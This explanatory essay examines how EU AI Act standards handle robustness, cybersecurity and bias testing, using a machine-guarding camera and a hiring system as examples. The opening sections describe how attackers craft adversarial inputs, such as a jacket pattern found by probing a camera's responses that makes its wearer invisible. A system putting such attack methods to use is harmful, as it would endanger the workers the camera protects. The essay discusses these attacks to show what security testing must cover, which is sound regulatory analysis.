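The limit of 0.1% does not apply to an attacker. Random trials measure how common failures are, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then use it repeatedly. Suppose one in a billion possible patterns on a jacket makes its wearer invisible to the camera. A test with 3,000 random patterns would have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding one. Instead of choosing patterns at random, an attacker who can observe how the camera responds can use each response to get closer to a failure. Once they find a pattern that works reliably, the failure rate for anyone wearing it is close to 100%, even though the statistical result was correct.

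A formal proof holds against an attacker who stays within ε, because it covers every input in the defined set, however the attacker produced it. But an attacker can also make a larger change, cover the lens or tamper with the network's training data.

Testers can also craft inputs to make the network fail. ISO's draft measures resistance to such attacks as the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when testers may change each one by up to a fixed amount. The result depends on how good the testers' attack is. If they find failures for 5% of images, a better attack might find them for 40%. The test therefore gives a minimum for the failure rate under attack, but a pass mark needs a maximum, which the 3,000 random trials provide only for ordinary use.

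ISO's draft treats resistance to crafted inputs as part of robustness, but the AI Act lists it under cybersecurity, so the same test could be relevant to two European standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both and notes that researchers had previously paid them little attention.

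### Testing the whole system

The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a 2023 JRC report on the proposed law, argues that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, of which the model is one essential component. With the camera, a pressure-sensitive mat around the press could stop it even if a crafted pattern deceived the network. But even a robust network offers no protection if an intruder can replace it through an unsecured software update.

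Assessing the whole system makes security more achievable but harder to express as a number. If the camera misses 0.1% of people and the mat independently misses 1%, both miss the same person 0.001% of the time. Multiplying the rates works for chance faults, but not for an attacker who disables the mat before walking past the camera.

CEN's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which went to enquiry in May 2026, covers tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Each has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving the problem, and on limiting its consequences. The testing clause covers resistance to tampered data, crafted inputs, confidentiality leaks and exploitation of the model, as well as combined attacks and red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers.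 Other clauses cover which events in a system's life trigger testing and how much testers should assume an attacker knows. That assumption can decide the result, because an attacker with a copy of the camera's network can search for failures much more efficiently than one who can only watch the press stop.

The draft is supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate, but the clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two other testing clauses and the start of the chapter on documentation. That leaves little room for pass marks for different attacks and systems. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice. CEN also states that the document does not guarantee protection against all attacks. These concessions are sensible because attacks keep changing, but they leave much of the decision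 about adequacy to the provider.

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only risks specific to AI and leaves the security of the surrounding computers and networks to other standards. A provider could therefore follow all of it and still have an insecure camera, so following this standard alone is not enough for the whole-system assessment that the JRC describes.

According to ETUC's newsletter of December 2025, the Commission reviewed an earlier working draft and identified a series of improvements the draft needed before it could become a harmonised standard. The newsletter doesn't list the improvements, but the drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite, so they were probably more than editorial. The Commission also said it would assess every requested standard before that standard's enquiry.

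### How specific a robustness standard can be

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot make robustness measurable on their own, because the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Their paper is mainly conceptual, but it also compares two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images.

In one study, researchers tested a detector of kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. They measured how often the attacks succeeded and how much the attacks reduced the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. In a second study, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. They also compared the AUROC before and after, but they changed the population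 instead of attacking the detector. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that what makes a system robust can change significantly even between similar uses.

The comparison shows that researchers test similar systems differently, but not that they have to. A hospital could use the kidney detector on a new population, and somebody could attack the tuberculosis detector, so a standard could require both tests for both systems. The example also complicates the paper's proposal for domain-specific standards. Both detectors belong to medical imaging, and a standard for that domain would still have to specify which disturbances apply to which detector.

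The proposal tries to deal with this by adding more layers. General standards would define terms and principles, and domain standards would list the relevant disturbances with their causes and remedies. The standards bodies would maintain a repository of suitable tests, metrics and benchmarks, and providers could propose new ones. This would keep methods more current than a standard that takes years to revise. But providers' contributions would only be informative, so using one would not give a presumption of conformity. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission's standardisation request already calls for standards to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

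A standard for cameras that stop machines could go beyond a range of options and fix how much dirt, glare and pixel loss a camera must withstand, which work clothes the test must include, and how many people the camera may miss. The Commission could use the new machinery rules to support such a standard, although it may simply copy the general wording of Article 15. EUROGIP notes that the rules' effect will depend on the precise content of the Commission's acts. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision to stop applying the AI Act directly to machinery, arguing that robust safety requirements are necessary where AI protects workers from injury or death.

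## Bias: a hiring system

People may disagree about how many melanomas a detector can acceptably miss, but they agree that each miss is an error. With bias, they also disagree about what to measure. The same system, tested on the same data, can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another.

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to choose which applicants to interview. Annex III of the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the system is high-risk. The employer is its deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

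### What the provider must examine

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the duty to look for and reduce bias in the data applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Hiring works this way, because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If the system rejects most applicants from one group, the next version will have few examples of good employees from that group to learn from.

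Article 10 also covers the assumptions behind the data, including what the data are supposed to measure. A provider that trains its system on managers' past ratings, for example, assumes those ratings reflect ability.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for specific groups and explain any trade-offs the provider made between technical solutions. The explanation of trade-offs is a natural place to justify choosing one measure of bias over another. The employer may see less than the authorities do, because the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to include performance by group only "when appropriate".

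### Sensitive data after the 2026 amendment

A provider can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to each one. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. Providers may still use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be insufficient. They must also secure the data, keep other parties from accessing them, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record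 why they were needed.

The main change is that the permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, although it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The employer can therefore check its own hiring for bias by ethnicity. It probably cannot send applicants' ethnicity to the provider, because other parties may not access that data, but it could send totals for each group. The permission also applies before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare.

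The digital rights group EDRi objects to the extension. Its *AI Omnibus deal* argues that bias detection should not make highly sensitive data a normal part of AI development. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that processing of such data remain "strictly necessary". The final text uses those words.

JTC 21 did not try to standardise the original permission. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, gave two reasons: it was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and the committee had no earlier work or specific expertise to draw on. He asked how anyone would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

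Even when a provider is allowed to use the data, it may not have enough. Applicants may decline to state their ethnicity, and results for small groups are as uncertain as those of a melanoma test with only 20 cases.

### Three measures of equality

Suppose the provider has enough data on two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants each. 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B are qualified for the job. The system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

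| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Precision | 400 of 450 (89%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |

Selection-rate parity means that the system accepts the same share of each group. This system fails, with 45% against 24%.

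The system has equal error rates, which means that qualified applicants have the same chance of rejection whatever their group, and unqualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance.

Equal precision means that the same share of accepted applicants is qualified in each group. The system also fails this test, because one in three interviewees from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A. An interviewer who noticed this would have a reason to be more sceptical of candidates from group B, including the 160 qualified ones.

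### Why the measures conflict

The provider cannot remove these differences by improving the software a little. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that links the measures. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

share of unqualified accepted = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of qualified accepted.

For group A, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, and for group B it is 0.25. If precision and the acceptance rate for qualified applicants are the same in both groups, the acceptance rate for unqualified applicants must be four times as high in A as in B. To raise precision in group B to 89% while still accepting 80% of the qualified applicants, the system would have to accept only 2.5% of the unqualified ones, or 20 people instead of 80. The selection rate for group B would then fall from 24% to 18%, widening the gap in selection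 rates between the groups.

Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

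*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The result concerns three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. Qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people must also have the same average score in both groups.

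A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *y* be the average score of qualified people in both groups, and *x* that of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to *p*, its share of qualified people, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. For group A this gives *x* = 1 − *y*, and for group B it gives *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. Both equations hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so the system must predict perfectly.

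A system can therefore meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. Allowing small differences doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of qualified people.

Even a system that predicted perfectly would not achieve selection-rate parity. It would accept 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, a larger gap than the imperfect system leaves. A lottery that accepted 30% of all applicants would achieve both selection-rate parity and equal error rates, but it would not help find qualified people.

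All these calculations depend on the label "qualified" being correct. Suppose that past managers underrated group B, and that 100 of its 800 "unqualified" applicants are in fact qualified. If the system accepts 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else labelled unqualified, it accepts 170 of the 300 people in group B who are really qualified. That is 57%, compared with 80% in group A, but the test would still show equal error rates.

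This is one reason Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, warn against metrics that treat past decisions as a neutral baseline. They recommend "bias transforming" metrics instead, such as comparisons of selection rates. But a gap in selection rates cannot show whether the cause is the system, the labels or a real difference in qualifications, so the provider has to investigate how the labels were produced.

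### The four-fifths rule and EU discrimination law

US federal agencies set a threshold for one of these measures in 1978. Under their guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring system's ratio is 24/45, or 0.53, so it fails. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcement against unintended discriminatory effects, but the four-fifths rule is still the best-known numerical test for bias in hiring.

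The rule is only a first test. An employer that fails it can defend its selection method by showing that the method is related to the job. Regulators can also find a problem when the ratio is above four-fifths, or disregard a gap based on very few people. This flexibility is necessary because the perfect system described above would fail the rule, with a ratio of only 0.40.

EU law has no equivalent number. Its equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The criterion is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An applicant must first present facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it.

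Statistics matter mostly at the first stage. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition. The court thought this gap did not appear large enough, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. A fixed ratio measured once, before a system goes on sale, cannot show whether a smaller gap persists.

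A strict rule on selection rates could also create a different legal problem for providers. The simplest way to equalise the rates is to set a lower cut-off score for group B, which treats individuals differently because of their group. EU law permits such positive action only within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

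### Metrics as evidence

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that this case-by-case approach is incompatible with building a fixed definition of fairness into software. Courts decide from the circumstances which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count and whether the employer had a good reason for it. Even the choice of population can be disputed. If the wording of a job advert deters qualified people in group B from applying, comparing applicants will not reveal it.

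The argument is convincing against using a metric as a verdict, but much weaker against using one as evidence. Wachter and colleagues themselves propose a standard statistic for courts, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, then repeats the comparison among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the hiring example, group B makes up 58% of rejected applicants and 35% of accepted ones, but among qualified applicants it makes up 29% of both.

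The disparity therefore disappears once the comparison accounts for qualifications. A court would then have to ask whether the definition of "qualified" is justified, which the statistic doesn't show. A requirement of five years of uninterrupted work, for example, may put women at a disadvantage, and the employer would have to show why the job needs it.

A standard could likewise require the provider to publish the counts in the table above for each group, and to investigate whenever the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8. The investigation would cover the labels, the job criteria and whether another system could find as many qualified people with a smaller gap between groups. Equinet advises equality bodies on using statistical evidence in legal cases, and a common format for the counts would make systems easier for them to compare.

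Making 0.8 a pass mark would work less well, because a provider could reach it without helping anyone. With group A at 45%, the system needs to accept 360 people from group B instead of 240. The provider could add 120 unqualified applicants to the interview list, and the employer would reject them at the interview. A provider could do the same if 0.8 were a trigger for review, but a reviewer who saw all the counts would notice that precision in group B had fallen from 67% to 44%.

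### "Unwanted" bias in prEN 18283

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias testing, fairness metrics and measures to reduce bias, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The draft standard on datasets lists it as a normative reference, so a provider following the dataset standard must also apply the relevant parts of the bias standard.

Its scope goes beyond Article 10 by including bias from the design of the algorithm as well as from data. But CEN also says it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The gap between 45% and 24% is therefore a defect if the provider of the hiring system specifies selection-rate parity, but not if it specifies equal error rates.

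Article 10 applies regardless of what the provider wants, and a provider may accept a bias that leads to unlawful discrimination. The scope adds "in the context of the AI Act" and says "includes", so the drafters may intend the legal test to apply as well. The requirements would need to state this explicitly. Otherwise, a provider could claim a presumption of conformity for a system with a bias that the provider never specified as unwanted. That presumption would not protect the employer from a rejected applicant's discrimination claim, which falls under the equality directives, not the AI Act.

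The draft takes the word "unwanted" from its international predecessors. One of them, ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), has sections on four fairness metrics. The hiring system passes three of them: equalized odds (both error rates are equal), equality of opportunity (qualified applicants have equal chances) and predictive equality (unqualified applicants have equal chances). It fails demographic parity, the report's name for selection-rate parity. A provider free to choose among these metrics could easily find one that its system passes. According to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), the report also defines 23 types of bias, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

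ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is closer to a procedure. It covers a system's life cycle, from identifying the people it affects to disposal, and includes steps for testing both the data and the running system. Acceptance criteria are set in the first phase, before design begins, which at least makes it harder to fit them to the results. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024) lists product managers and procurement teams among those who would use the document to define these criteria, so the organisations that build and buy the system would decide how much bias is acceptable.

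CEN and CENELEC have adopted TS 12791 as a European specification. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that the existing documents avoid the questions of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. The European drafters also found this difficult. In Davenport's outline of the bias draft from June 2025, the heading for measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". The committee circulated a new working draft in March 2026, and the trade union confederation ETUC proposed more guidance on mitigation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

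### Who should choose the measure

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt describe three options for the committee in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). The committee could answer the moral questions itself, though it has little democratic legitimacy to do so. It could write down whatever its members already agree on, which would leave the hard choices to the companies that develop and use AI. Laux and his colleagues favour a third option, in which standards require minimum testing and public reporting so that people with more legitimacy can decide locally.

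Other critics object to the committee's membership and procedures. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, describes the standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, accept that the process works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. They consider it seriously deficient for fundamental rights because it lacks public scrutiny, accountability and opportunities to participate. On this view, the committee would be better suited to writing the test for the camera on the press than the test for the hiring system.

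The Carnegie Endowment (2024) defends standards, arguing that mature ones would make expectations clear and compliance cheaper. It cites the EU's data protection regulation, whose lack of clarity harmed small and medium-sized companies most. Davis and Schmidt share many of the critics' doubts but see advantages in delegation, since standards bodies have technical expertise and can adapt faster than legislators. They add that a European committee has an easier task than an international one, because EU fundamental rights law already gives it some direction. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on those rights.

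More diverse membership would improve the committee's decisions, but it would not remove the conflict between the measures. The legitimacy problem would remain if the committee chose no measure, because the provider would then choose one with even less of a public mandate. Parliament or the Commission could choose a single measure for hiring, but it would have to suit jobs with very different applicants and would still be subject to the equality directives.

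The proposal by Laux and colleagues is more practical, and the committee could implement much of it without deciding which measure is right. It could require providers to report all three measures for each group, along with their uncertainty and where the labels came from. The Act only partly provides for this, because the technical documentation goes to authorities and not to applicants or their unions.
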